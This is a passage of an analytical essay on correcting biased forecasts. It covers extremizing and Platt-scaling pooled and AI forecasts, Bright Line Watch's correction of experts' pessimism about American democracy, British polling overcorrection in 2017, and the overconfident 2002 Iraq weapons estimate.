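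Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, looked for a way to choose the amount without consulting the outcomes. He took it from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, who had studied how to pool estimates of a quantity when nobody knows how the experts' information overlaps. Their method moves the average away from a baseline, such as the value everyone would have given before seeing any evidence. Applied to log odds, it is

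pooled log odds = b + d × (average log odds − b),

where b is the baseline log odds and d has the role of a. As the number of forecasters grows, d approaches √3, or about 1.73. This lies within the confidence interval for the best value in the data on 69 geopolitical events. With a baseline of 50%, b is zero and the formula reduces to the usual one.

Sevilla then compared the methods on 899 Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight.

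| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Average of log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Log odds extremized from 50%, best factor in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log odds extremized from 50%, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Log odds extremized from 36%, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.106 | 0.340 |

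The factor from theory did almost as well as the one fitted in hindsight, which is good evidence that overfitting does not explain the whole benefit. But the test can't show whether the benefit would last, because it includes questions from the years when Metaculus forecasters were underconfident.

The better result with a 36% baseline deserves less trust. Sevilla took that figure from the share of the same questions that had resolved "yes", which he admitted was "in a sense cheating", though he found the share fairly stable over time. The result is also hard to reconcile with Simon M's finding that Metaculus users give "yes" too much probability. Lowering the baseline from 50% to 36% multiplies all pooled odds by about 1.5, which raises forecasts that were already too high by Simon M's account.

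Neyman was cautious about this use of his work. In a reply to Sevilla, he explained that 1.73 is the best factor against an adversary who arranges the experts' information to make the pool do as badly as possible, under the condition that, roughly, each additional expert adds less than the one before. A typical group may need a different factor. He suspected that forecasters who agree closely should get less extremizing, since they probably share more information, and he thought data should ultimately determine the amount. He also questioned what a baseline means for log odds. Another commenter answered that even odds are just as arbitrary, and suggested taking the baseline from the pooled forecast on an earlier version of the same question.

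### Recalibrating AI forecasters

Developers of AI forecasting systems now face the same choice. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system built on language models, which tend to hedge towards 50%. The system's last step is Platt scaling (logistic recalibration), which is the same as the formula with γ and δ. The paper shows that this scaling generalizes extremizing log odds.

Metaculus runs tournaments for forecasting bots. When it applied logistic recalibration to the bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments, their Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were statistically significant. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports similar gains for some older models:

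| Model | Single answer | Average of several answers | Single answer after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.143 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.139 |

The figures are Brier scores, and the averages combine three answers for Claude and ten for Llama. Recalibration helped both models more than averaging did. For another model, Qwen3-32B, the two methods scored about the same, with 0.142 for recalibration and 0.143 for averaging ten answers.

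These gains show that the forecasts had some consistent error, but not necessarily that the models were hedging, because Platt scaling can also pull forecasts inward or lower all of them. Extremizing by a fixed amount tests for hedging more directly, and it made forecasts worse in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). Raising the odds of an AI ensemble's average forecasts to the power √3 increased the Brier score by only 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, but increased a measure of inconsistency between forecasts of an event and of its opposite by 61%. For example, if an AI gives an event 70% and its opposite 50%, the two add up to 120% instead of 100%. Extremizing with √3 raises the 70% to 81% and leaves the 50% unchanged, so the total rises to 131%.

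Fitting the parameters to a system's own record avoids relying on a badly chosen constant, but the test must then use new questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits a shared curve plus a separate shift for each of nine question sources. It measures the gain by leaving out one forecast at a time, but other forecasts on the same question can stay in the fitting data. The paper includes the caveat that its estimates may therefore be optimistic.

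If a forecaster gives the less likely of two events the higher probability, raising the odds to a positive power and multiplying them by a constant keeps the events in the wrong order, even when the fit is perfect. For Claude Sonnet 4, a standard measure of how well forecasts separate events from non-events was 0.723 both before and after recalibration. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) recalibrated seven models and likewise found that calibration improved while the ranking of cases barely changed.

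Many bot makers also limit how extreme their bots' forecasts can be. In a Metaculus survey of an autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the prize winners capped their bots' probabilities, and winners who did so tended to score higher. One likely reason is that a bot that misreads a question or relies on outdated news may assign the wrong answer a probability near 100%, and one such mistake can cancel the small gains from many correct forecasts.

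### Rare catastrophes and the choice of reference point

When events are rare, the harm from extremizing can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a group gives each of many unrelated disasters a 5% chance, and 5% is right. Extremizing from 50% with a = 2 squares the odds of 1 to 19 and gives 0.28%. This improves the score whenever a disaster doesn't happen, which is 19 times in 20. In a set of 20 questions, there is a 36% chance that no disaster happens and the correction improves every score. The expected Brier score rises only from 0.0475 to 0.0497, while the expected log score gets about 50% worse. An analyst who tuned a with the Brier score might hardly notice that she had cut a correct risk estimate by a factor of 18.

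A more basic problem is that 50% may be the wrong starting point. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, and combining their evidence should raise the forecast. The usual formula lowers it, because 30% is below 50%. With a = 2, extremizing from 50% gives 16%, while starting from 20% gives 42%.

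The same thing happens when everyone gives a catastrophe a 5% chance. The table shows the pooled estimate for different reference points.

| Reference point | Pooled estimate, a = 1.5 | Pooled estimate, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 21.5% |
| 0.1% | 27.6% | 73.5% |

With a = 2, changing the reference point from 50% to 1% raises the answer from 0.28% to 21.5%, a factor of almost 80, even though the formula and the unanimous 5% forecast stay the same. The reference point is the probability the forecasters are assumed to have started from. If they all started at 1% and found separate reasons for concern, their combined evidence supports a probability above 5%, whereas if they started at 50% and found separate reasons for reassurance, it supports one below 5%.

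An analyst can look up the reference point for rain, but for a catastrophe without precedent she would have to ask each forecaster what probability he gave before considering the specific evidence, and the answers may differ widely. She would also have to ask how much of the evidence the forecasters share. If they have mostly read the same arguments, *a* should be close to 1 and the reference point hardly matters. Without good answers to both questions, she is better off leaving the pooled probability unchanged, because she doesn't know which way to move it.

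The choice of pooling method can change an estimate a great deal, even without extremizing. Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 7.0%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.3%. The arithmetic mean here depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. If the lowest estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean stays at 7.0%, while the geometric pool falls by about half, to 0.6%. If the highest estimate instead rises from 20% to 40%, the arithmetic mean nearly doubles to 13.7%, while the geometric pool rises only to 1.9%.

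The better choice depends on why the three disagree. If each has a different theory of the risk, and each theory is equally likely to be correct, the chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of their forecasts. If they are all interpreting the same kind of evidence with random errors that are symmetrical on the log-odds scale, the geometric mean removes those errors better. The geometric mean has done well mostly on geopolitical and other ordinary questions, which is weak evidence about how it would handle disagreements between theories of an unprecedented event.

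The geometric mean also fails when anyone answers 0%, because one person's zero odds make the pooled odds zero. In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues say that analysts usually replace such answers with a small number like 1%, but that they themselves know of no principled way to choose the number. If the first of the three people had said 0%, replacing it with 0.1% would give a pooled probability of 1.3%, and replacing it with 1% would give 2.9%.

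Powell and colleagues propose a pooling formula that also accounts for a minority far from everyone else, like the person who says 20%. It detects the minority from the skew of the forecasts and uses past outcomes to determine whether to move the pooled probability towards or away from it. This improved accuracy on a large set of geopolitical and general-knowledge questions. For catastrophes that have never happened, there are no past outcomes to show whether the minority tends to be right.

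## Correcting experts' pessimism about American democracy

Forecasts of harm to American democracy can be as alarming as forecasts of catastrophe, but many have deadlines, after which their accuracy can be checked. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor democratic practices in the United States, has asked political science faculty for such forecasts since 2018. Since late 2024 it has also published corrected versions, because harmful events had happened about half as often as the experts forecast.

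### How pessimistic the experts were

In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Andrew Little and Bright Line Watch checked the forecasts from four earlier surveys. They looked at 69 events that would clearly be bad for democracy and whose outcomes they knew, such as election disputes leading to violence that killed more than ten people. An average of 254 experts had forecast each event. The experts gave the events an average probability of about 45%, and 22% of them happened. In the October 2024 survey, just before the presidential election, the average probability was 44%, and 11% of the events happened.

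Individual experts were most accurate when they thought an event very unlikely. Their forecasts below 10% averaged 5%, and those events happened 3% of the time. Events they gave a 40% to 50% chance happened less than a quarter of the time, and events they gave more than a 90% chance happened 61% of the time.

The median forecast for each event was a better guide:

| Median forecast | Events | Happened |
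|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 13 | about 1 |
| Above 75% | 16 | 13 |

The figure in the middle row follows from the overall share of 22%. The experts distinguished likely events from unlikely ones well, and their median forecasts were far too high mainly in the lower and middle parts of the scale. Someone who knew only that the forecasts averaged 45% and that 22% of the events happened might have halved every forecast. That would have cut a median forecast of 90% to 45%, although about 80% of the events in that forecast's range happened.

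Scholars of American politics were the least pessimistic group, although they overestimated the probability of harmful events by almost 20 percentage points. Respondents from smaller subfields or from outside political science were the most pessimistic, and their forecasts were only slightly better than giving every event 50%. The quarter of experts who rated American democracy lowest also did only slightly better than that. Experts who had completed only one or two surveys were more pessimistic and less accurate than those who had completed ten or more. Little also mentions a study of existential risk in which experts were much more pessimistic than superforecasters, but there are no outcomes to show which group was right.

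Some of the experts' error may come from overestimating the chance of any change, rather than from pessimism. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers did this on all kinds of questions, and most of the events in these surveys would also be changes. Little would have needed forecasts of many neutral or good events to separate the two biases, but Bright Line Watch had asked about only nine. If the experts overestimate change in general, it is still right to lower their forecasts of harm, but their forecasts of democratic improvement need lowering too.

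### The correction curve

To correct the medians, Little fitted a generalized additive model, here a smooth curve that maps the median forecast to the log odds of the event. The curve can bend, so the size of the correction can vary with the forecast. The model lowers 50% to 14%, 65% to 30%, 70% to 41% and 80% to 65%, but leaves 98% almost unchanged. The recalibration formula with γ = 1.75 and δ = 0.16 comes within about two points of these values, so the correction amounts to a large cut in the odds combined with some extremizing.

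Little fitted a similar curve to the individual forecasts. He then compared mean squared errors, which are the same as Brier scores:

| Forecast | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

His benchmark is 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. A harder benchmark is 0.17, the score for giving every event a 22% chance, though nobody knew in advance that about 22% of the events would happen. The raw medians were no better than 0.17, and individual experts were worse. The corrected medians beat it easily, because the experts' forecasts contained information about which events were more likely.

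Little measured these gains on the same 69 events he used to fit the curves and reports no test on other events, so the gains overstate what to expect on new ones. The general reduction in forecasts is safer to rely on than the exact shape of the curve. Subtracting 23 points from every individual forecast would have lowered the squared error by about 0.05, which is most of the gain from correcting individuals. The curve lowers forecasts most near 50%, but only 13 medians lay between 50% and 75%. If one of those 13 events happened and all were independent, the true rate for such forecasts could be anywhere from almost zero to 36%.

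Little says that the events' outcomes are almost certainly correlated, which makes a confidence interval hard to construct. He is still reasonably confident that the bias is real, because it was large and consistent across surveys. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of only 0.1, the 69 events would provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

The result of the 2024 election probably increased the measured bias. Experts thought it very likely that Trump would attack the counting of mail votes that year, and that he would encourage violence or intimidation during voting or counting. But he won, and Kamala Harris quickly conceded, so he had little reason to dispute the count. If he had narrowly lost, several harmful events might have happened together, and the measured bias would have been smaller.

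### Nine forecasts for Trump's second term

Bright Line Watch applied Little's curve under new conditions almost immediately. In *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024), it asked 539 experts about the coming administration and used the curve to correct their forecasts of nine harmful events. In the table, "about" marks corrected values estimated with the formula above.

| Event | Raw | Corrected | Outcome |
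|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a prosecution over the 2020 election or January 6 | 98% | 98% | Happened |
| Trump pardoning himself | 79% | about 62% | Open |
| Ordering an investigation of Biden or another leading Democrat | 75% | about 52% | Happened, read broadly |
| Creating a board to review generals | 70% | 41% | Open |
| Deporting millions of immigrants | 67% | about 36% | Open |
| Using federal regulators to challenge a broadcast licence | 65% | 30% | Unclear |
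| Firing tens of thousands of civil servants | 63% | about 29% | Probably happened |
| Removal of the Senate parliamentarian by June 2025 | 50% | 14% | Did not happen |
| Trump trying to stay in power after January 2029 | 45% | about 10% | Open |

Trump pardoned nearly everyone charged over the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, as Bright Line Watch recorded in *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025). *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that he later told his attorney general to prosecute his political enemies. His administration also announced an investigation of Letitia James, New York's Democratic attorney general. Whether that settles the third forecast depends on whether she counts as a leading Democrat. The Supreme Court let the administration go ahead with sweeping layoffs of federal workers. The broadcasting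 regulator's chair put pressure on the network ABC, though it is unclear whether that counts as challenging a licence. Elizabeth MacDonough was still the Senate parliamentarian at the end of June 2025.

On the four events with an outcome, the raw forecasts have a Brier score of 0.11 and the corrected ones 0.19. Without the disputed investigation, the scores are 0.13 and 0.17. The correction greatly improved the forecast about the parliamentarian, but it did more harm to the one about the firings, lowering it from a reasonable 63% to about 29%.

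This comparison favours the raw forecasts, because nobody can rule out most of the nine events until the term ends in January 2029. If none of the other five happens, the correction will win by 0.17 to 0.29. If two of those five other than the self-pardon happen, the raw forecasts will win.

### Comparing the corrected forecasts with Metaculus

In February 2025, Bright Line Watch asked experts and Metaculus forecasters the same 15 political questions, and the experts were much more worried. They gave a 51% chance that before 2026 Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use the military inside the country. Metaculus forecasters gave 20%. The experts' median probability that he would adjourn Congress was 40%, compared with 8% for the forecasters. Several of the experts' medians were close to 50%, which Bright Line Watch notes can be a sign that forecasters lack information.

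After the correction, the experts' forecasts were much closer to Metaculus's, with a correlation of 0.66. The largest remaining gaps were on whether the Senate would confirm Kash Patel as director of the FBI and whether a chamber of Congress would pass new limits on voting or registration. The corrected forecasts gave both events lower probabilities than Metaculus did, and both happened. The correction did improve the forecast on the Insurrection Act, because it lowered the probability that Trump would invoke it that year, and he did not invoke it. The correction depends only on the median forecast, so two events with the same median get the same adjustment, even if one is the confirmation of a nominee already before the Senate and the other is the use of an emergency power that presidents rarely invoke.

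Agreeing with Metaculus also doesn't make a forecast accurate. Metaculus forecasters expected Bright Line Watch's experts to rate American democracy at 50 out of 100 at the end of 2025. The experts who answered before the US raid on Venezuela in early January rated it 60, and those who answered afterwards rated it 56. The Metaculus forecasters were too pessimistic on this question, even though they had no known pessimistic bias.

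*Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) provides a better test. It applied the curve to ten threats that might occur by the end of 2026. The table covers seven of them, and "about" marks the three raw medians calculated from the corrected ones.

| Event by the end of 2026 | Raw | Corrected | Metaculus | By August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government seeks to revoke citizenship for later conduct | about 75% | 53% | 60% | Happened |
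| Justice Department overrides normal procedures against a critic | about 70% | 41% | 67% | Happened |
| Government alters or delays economic data | 80% | 65% | 59% | Not yet |
| Officials tell law enforcement to ignore a court order | about 75% | 53% | 63% | Not yet |
| Government imprisons a US citizen abroad | 70% | 41% | 23% | Not yet |
| Trump invokes the Insurrection Act | 65% | 30% | | Not yet |
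| Government suspends habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court | 50% | 14% | | Not yet |

If none of the last five happens before the deadline, the raw forecasts will score 0.36 and the corrected ones 0.22. This is good provisional evidence for the correction, because Little fitted the curve before the experts made these forecasts. Another of the ten events has happened: the Justice Department overrode its procedures to protect the president's allies. Including it would narrow the gap, because lowering the forecast of an event that then happens always worsens the score.

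On the five questions with a Metaculus figure, Metaculus would score 0.21, the experts' corrected forecasts 0.29 and their original forecasts 0.37. The correction would have brought the experts about halfway to the accuracy of Metaculus. But the corrected forecasts would still have scored worse than answering 50% to every question.

### The correction in July 2026

Bright Line Watch still corrects its experts' forecasts. For *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), it surveyed 568 experts in July and fitted a curve of the same general kind to past median forecasts and outcomes. It plotted raw and corrected forecasts for six events but did not compare their accuracy. The experts' corrected forecast was a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. The forecast on Metaculus was 17%, and forecasts from three AI systems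 ranged from 26% to 42%.

Bright Line Watch also asked what would follow if each event happened. The experts gave an average 27% chance that, if a losing candidate refused to concede, that candidate or nobody would be in office by the end of January 2027. Bright Line Watch thinks this is probably too high as well, but it did not adjust the figure because it had no record of similar forecasts from which to estimate a correction. It therefore estimated the chance that an attempt would both happen and succeed by multiplying a corrected probability by an uncorrected one.

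The experts making the forecasts have also changed. For its 2024 surveys, Bright Line Watch used an updated mailing list originally built from the programme of a 2016 political science conference. By September 2025, it had switched to the 2024 programme. This probably brought in many newcomers, and in Little's data people new to the surveys were the most pessimistic. If so, the old curve would correct the new group too little. But experts who know about the correction may already be lowering their own forecasts.

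Experts' forecasts of their own ratings also show how quickly an error can change direction. In November 2024 they rated American democracy at 67 and expected to give it 53 in 2027. By February 2025 their rating had dropped to 55, and they expected 47 in 2027. By July 2026 the rating had risen to 60. The experts first underestimated how fast their rating would fall, and their second forecast now looks too low, although 2027 has yet to come.

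### Eleven events out of 37

The July report also counted events in the US Democracy Threat Index, a set of questions that Bright Line Watch runs with Metaculus. Of the 37 events the index tracked for 2025 and 2026, 11 (30%) had already happened with more than four months to go, compared with 22% of the 69 earlier events. But the two sets contain different events, so the comparison can't show that harmful events have become more common or that the experts' old pessimism was justified. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the index depends on who selects its questions. Adding more unlikely disasters to the list would lower the percentage without any change in the country.

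The 11 events are also closely related. The Justice Department pursued the president's opponents, shielded his allies and sought to take away citizenship, and the White House told agencies to target his critics. A president with firm control of the Justice Department could have caused all four. If the 37 outcomes were independent, 11 events would be consistent with an underlying rate of about 17% to 46%. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the 37 outcomes would provide only as much information as about eight independent ones, and the range would widen to roughly 10% to 63%. Both ranges include the experts' old average forecast of 45% and the old frequency of 22%.

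Two of the 11 show a different problem with counting. Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post, and a 13% chance that a government department would give a company a large benefit after spending linked to the president. Two AI systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, gave both events more than 90% because they had found cases that appeared to qualify. Metaculus then ruled that both had happened. The human forecasters were wrong partly because they missed what had already happened, and raising or lowering their forecasts by a fixed amount would not have corrected that.

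The index will soon allow a fuller test of the correction. In September 2025, well after Little had fitted the first curve, the experts forecast all of the index's original questions, most of which close on December 31, 2026. Bright Line Watch has said it will assess the accuracy of the Metaculus forecasts it collected for comparison. It could also score the experts' raw and corrected forecasts on the same events, though the result would mostly show how well the correction worked under one administration.

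## Overcorrecting after a public failure: British polls and Iraq's weapons

Bright Line Watch could estimate its correction from 69 past events. Pollsters and intelligence agencies often correct themselves after a single conspicuous failure, under pressure from the press and politicians not to repeat it. British pollsters overstated support for Labour in 2015, changed their methods, and in most cases understated it in 2017. US intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and overestimated its weapons in 2002.

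### Two diagnoses of the 2015 polls

The final polls before the May 2015 British general election had the Conservatives and Labour tied at 34% on average. The Conservatives won 38% of the vote and Labour 31%, a lead of about 6.5 points before rounding.

The pollsters' trade associations appointed an independent inquiry. In *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016) considered eight possible causes and concluded that the main one was unrepresentative samples. Pollsters had interviewed too many Labour supporters and too few Conservatives, and their weighting had not fixed the imbalance. Their estimates of who would vote were also poor, but the inquiry found little evidence that these had caused the miss. It still recommended that firms review how they estimated turnout.

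According to the statistics magazine Significance, the polling firm ComRes had proposed a different diagnosis months earlier, by June 2015, that turnout had varied between social groups in a way a model could capture. Its Voter Turnout Model predicted turnout mainly from age and social grade. In a British Polling Council report on changes to polling methods, ComRes said the model would have given its final 2015 poll a 5-point Conservative lead, and concluded that the critical factor was turnout "rather than sampling".

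This was a weak test because the 2015 polls had understated the Conservative lead by about 6.5 points, so any adjustment that added 5 points would have passed, whatever its rationale. The number of firms that had been wrong added little evidence, since they had all missed the same election in the same direction. Together they had something close to one past error, which is rarely enough to justify a full correction.

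Other firms changed their turnout methods too. ICM weighted its respondents so that turnout in each combination of age and social grade matched 2015. Kantar modelled turnout from people's stated intentions, their age and whether they had voted last time. Ipsos MORI stopped counting people who said they voted only sometimes, rarely or never. At the same time, several firms were improving their samples, as the inquiry had advised. Ipsos MORI and Kantar made sure they did not have too many graduates, ICM gave less weight to people with a strong interest in politics, and YouGov changed its panel and quotas.

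### The 2017 polls with and without turnout weights

In June 2017 the Conservatives finished 3 points ahead of Labour and lost their majority in Parliament. The table compares that result with the Conservative lead in eight firms' final polls, as published by the British Polling Council (2017). The third column shows how much turnout weighting changed the lead, based on Sturgis and Jennings (2017), who compared slightly earlier polls with and without the weights. The last column subtracts that change from the final lead.

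| Firm | Final Conservative lead | Points added by turnout weights in an earlier poll | Estimated final lead without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kantar | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Opinium | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| YouGov | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Ipsos MORI | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Panelbase | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| ComRes | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| ICM | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the effect of the weights may have changed between the two polls. Before turnout adjustments, Ipsos MORI's final poll had the parties level, as the table estimates, but ICM's had a Conservative lead of 6 points, not the 3 the table estimates. Even with ICM's actual figure, removing the turnout weights reduces the average miss from nearly 5 points to less than 2.

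In 2015, turnout weights had added less than one point to the Conservative lead. Sturgis and Jennings give two reasons for the increase. Many firms had made their procedures stricter, and young voters had moved further towards Labour, which widened the gap between them and older voters. The wider gap would have enlarged the correction even if firms had not changed their procedures. If a turnout model moves 10% of the total weight from young respondents to old ones, the Conservative lead rises by a tenth of the difference between the leads in the two groups. That adds 2 points if the difference is 20 points and 5 points if it is 50.

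A week before the vote, Wells (2017) wrote in *The pollsters' experimental election* that the differences between firms came almost entirely from how they treated turnout. Sturgis and Jennings published their comparison two days before the vote and warned that the stricter procedures seemed to rely on getting turnout wrong to offset samples with too many likely voters.

After the 2017 election, John Curtice, the British Polling Council's president, reported in The Conversation that the unweighted answers in the final polls gave the Conservatives an average lead of one point. In 2015, both the unweighted answers and the published figures had shown a tie. The unweighted answers therefore missed the Conservative lead by about 6.5 points in 2015 but only about 2 in 2017. No pollster would publish unweighted answers, which usually include too few young and working-class people, and some of their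 accuracy in 2017 was probably luck. But the change suggests that better samples had removed much of the old bias, and that the turnout adjustments then corrected for it again.

Misdiagnosing the cause was only part of the pollsters' mistake. They knew the size of the 2015 bias, but not how much of it would remain after they improved their samples. A firm that blamed sampling alone could still have overcorrected by adding a turnout adjustment as a precaution. YouGov did blame sampling, and its final poll still overstated the Conservative lead by 4 points. However, a separate YouGov model of individual constituencies correctly pointed to no party winning a majority.

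Survation and Kantar came closest among the firms in the table, and Survation had kept its 2015 methods. This is weaker evidence against correction than it may seem, because Survation had almost no error to correct. Its last telephone poll of the 2015 campaign, which it did not publish before the count, had the Conservatives ahead by 37% to 31%.

Higher turnout among younger people may also help explain why models based on 2015 failed, but it is unlikely to account for adjustments as large as ICM's. Some post-election estimates showed higher turnout among people under 50, but the British Election Study, which interviews a random sample face to face, found no surge among the youngest. Sturgis and Jennings had also found that young people were no more likely than in 2015 to say they would vote.

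Correcting for the 2017 error would also have been a mistake. In 2019, the final polls from British Polling Council members were the most accurate since 2005, but they understated the Conservatives by 1.4 points and overstated Labour by 0.5. Final polls overstated Labour again in 2024. British polls had usually erred in this direction before 2015, so a modest correction towards the Conservatives, estimated from many elections, would have been easier to defend than a correction for the full error at the last election.

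### Recalled votes in the United States

American pollsters faced a similar choice after understating support for Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020. Global Strategy Group's *Improving Polling Accuracy in 2025 and Beyond* (2025) describes how the firm examined nearly 30,000 interviews and attributed the 2020 error mainly to who had declined to answer. In June 2021, the firm began weighting by recalled vote, which meant asking people how they had voted in the last presidential election and adjusting the sample so that their answers matched a target.

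Many polling firms used past votes in some form in 2024. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) compared polls from the last two weeks of each campaign. The errors are in percentage points on the margin between the two main parties.

| Election | Average size of error | Average overstatement of Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 2020 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
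| 2024 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The polls improved without overshooting, but the table can't show how much of the improvement came from weighting by recalled votes. Pasek and colleagues tested the method more directly by reweighting the interviews from several dozen surveys. With demographic weights alone, the surveys overstated Democrats by 5.1 points on average. Adding 2020 vote to the weights reduced this to 3.4 points on almost the same surveys, removing about a third of the bias that remained after demographic weighting.

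The benefit was less clear across the industry. Pasek and colleagues found that firms that used past votes had inconsistent results, and some firms did as well without them. An early analysis in Good Morning America's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* found lower errors among pollsters who relied heavily on recalled votes, but these pollsters also differed in how they reached people and what other weights they used.

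Weighting by recalled vote has an advantage over a fixed adjustment for the last polling error because the correction depends on the people in the new sample. If that sample already contains the right mix of past Trump and Biden voters, the weights barely change the result. The British turnout models, by contrast, kept adding to the Conservative lead after the samples had improved. In the 2022 midterm elections, a fixed adjustment would have made the polls less accurate. They overstated Republicans by 0.6 points, and correcting for the whole 2020 error would have increased that to 5.2 points.

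However, weighting by recalled vote corrects only for imbalance in how people say they voted. People misremember or misreport their votes, and a sample that matches the last electorate may not match the next one. In 2024, Americans who had not voted in 2020 leaned Republican and made up more of the electorate than the polls implied. Turnout also rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden. In Britain, ICM weighted partly by past vote in 2015 and still missed. ComRes (2017) weighted its final poll by past vote and then applied its turnout model, which gave the Conservatives a lead 7 points too large.

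### Iraq's hidden programme and its missing weapons

After the Gulf War, international inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was much larger than US intelligence had realised. One of its methods for enriching uranium had gone entirely undetected. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq also admitted to a larger biological weapons programme than it had declared.

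In October 2002, US agencies estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the nuclear judgment. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

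A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman reported on the failure in 2005. It described analysts who had been shaken by their underestimate before the Gulf War and were determined not to repeat it. But it put much of the blame on particular pieces of evidence and the way analysts handled them:

- An Iraqi defector known as Curveball, whom American analysts had not been able to question themselves, invented mobile laboratories for biological weapons.
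- Analysts decided that aluminium tubes meant for rockets were parts for uranium centrifuges.
- Satellites photographed suspected chemical sites more often, and analysts took the additional activity they saw as a sign that production was increasing.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, though it said they worked in a climate that discouraged doubt.

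Any of these mistakes could have happened without the earlier miss. The fear of repeating that miss probably did more harm by changing what analysts accepted as proof. Because Iraq had hidden a programme before 1991, analysts who found little in 2002 could take that as a sign of good concealment. The commission criticised them for, in effect, requiring evidence that the weapons did not exist.

Some allowance for concealment was reasonable. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that a country has a secret programme. A search of a suspect site finds nothing 60% of the time if the programme exists and 95% of the time if it doesn't. After five independent searches that find nothing, her probability should fall to 29%. But if she overcorrects for having missed evidence in the past, and assumes the country hides things so well that an empty search is equally likely either way, her probability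 stays at 80% however many searches find nothing.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who had reviewed the case for the CIA, is more forgiving in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He argues that the agencies' conclusion was plausible given Saddam's record, including his past use of chemical weapons and obstruction of inspectors. Better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but probably would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had no active programmes. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had such weapons, which makes American politics a less convincing explanation.

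Jervis's account makes it harder to say how much the analysts overcorrected. The programme discovered in 1991 exposed a weakness in the analysts' methods, but it was also evidence that Saddam sought nuclear weapons and could hide the work. Both were good reasons to raise their estimate. They had much less reason to state it so confidently, given how little new evidence they had.

### Blame for misses and blame for false alarms

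The Iraq estimate also came a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which critics blamed the agencies for failing to foresee. When no weapons turned up in Iraq, critics blamed them for seeing a threat that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this alternation "accountability ping-pong". An agency criticised for missing a threat starts issuing warnings on less evidence, which leads to more false alarms. After criticism for those, it requires more evidence again. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) describes the resulting priority as "don't make the last mistake".

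Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory to explain why this need not improve accuracy. The theory separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how readily they raise an alarm. In their example, an analyst must judge whether authoritarian governments are stable or unstable. Suppose half the governments are unstable, and the strength of the evidence for instability follows a bell curve in each group, with the two averages one standard deviation apart. The analyst warns whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

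| Threshold for a warning | Unstable governments correctly flagged | Stable governments wrongly flagged | All governments misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, after blame for false alarms | 31% | 7% | 38% |
| Halfway between the averages | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| Low, after blame for missed threats | 93% | 69% | 38% |

An agency that switches from the high threshold to the low one catches three times as many unstable governments but misjudges the same number of governments in total. Its critics may still think it has learned from its mistake. If better methods moved the two averages two standard deviations apart, the halfway threshold would flag 84% of unstable governments and only 16% of stable ones.

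A low threshold may still be right if a missed threat would do far more harm than a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers think elected leaders should make that choice openly, while analysts report the probability as accurately as they can. A leader who considers even a 1% chance of an attack intolerable can defend acting on it, but should not press analysts to call it 20%. If they do, the leader can no longer tell how likely they think the attack is, and may add a margin of safety to a number that already includes one.

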